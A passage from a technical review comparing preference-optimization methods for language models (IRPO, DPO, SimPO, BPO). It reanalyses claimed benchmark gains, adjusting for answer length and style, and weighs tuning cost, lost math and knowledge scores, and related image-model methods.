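| Llama, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 46.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama, answer length (characters) | 2,000 | 1,795 | 2,187 | 1,720 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard, raw (%) | 36.0 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 33.9 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard, style-controlled (%) | 30.9 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

The paper claims gains of up to 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 over methods with equally few settings to tune. That figure is the difference between the raw win rates of IRPO (38.1%) and DPO (22.7%) on Mistral-Instruct. IRPO's answers are twice as long as DPO's in that comparison, and the gain shrinks to 2.7 points with length control. The claimed gain of 4.6 points on Arena-Hard matches the raw difference between length-normalized IRPO (13.9%) and DPO (9.3%) on Mistral-Base. That gain looks more reliable because it grows to 5.7 points with style control.

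IRPO's best result is the length-normalized Llama run, which gives shorter answers than DPO and beats it by 5.7 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, a gap of between two and three standard errors. But on Arena-Hard, the same model trails DPO by 2 points in raw win rate and ties with it after style control. In the other three settings, SimPO beats both versions of IRPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

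These scores don't show whether IRPO is better than BPO, because the SimPO baseline for this Llama setup is 3 points lower than the one Kim and colleagues used. IRPO beats its SimPO baseline by 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 for BPO over its own.

The practical argument for IRPO is that it has fewer settings to tune than SimPO. One IRPO run took 3.7 hours, longer than DPO's 2.0 or SimPO's 1.5, because of the classifier. But SimPO needs a search over both β and γ, which Jang and colleagues put at 27 hours, compared with 11 for IRPO. They also show that SimPO's scores depend heavily on γ. DPO takes the least time to tune, at 6 hours.

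None of the methods preserved the Llama model's arithmetic. Its GSM8K score fell from 78.1 to 54.6 with IRPO, 56.6 with SimPO and 51.2 with DPO, so having a reference policy did not prevent the drop. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, IRPO lost 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 for DPO.

### Image models

The closest relative of these methods outside text is *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025), which fine-tunes image generators whose likelihoods can be computed or approximated. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, which train a second network, the discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones. Its discriminator is the density ratio between the image model and a frozen reference copy. Given unlimited data and a flexible model, minimizing the loss makes the model match the distribution of real images.

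This is the logistic form of direct imitation learning, with real images as the chosen responses. The denominator samples come from the reference model, so the method avoids the weak step of substituting rejected responses for reference samples. But it does not learn from preference labels.

*One-step Diffusion Models with Bregman Density Ratio Matching* uses the wider Bregman family to compress a slow image generator into a single-step one, without using preferences. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) trains image models on preferences, but it starts from a divergence between policies, which makes it closer to f-PO than to BPO. The pairwise Bregman losses don't seem to have been tried on images yet.
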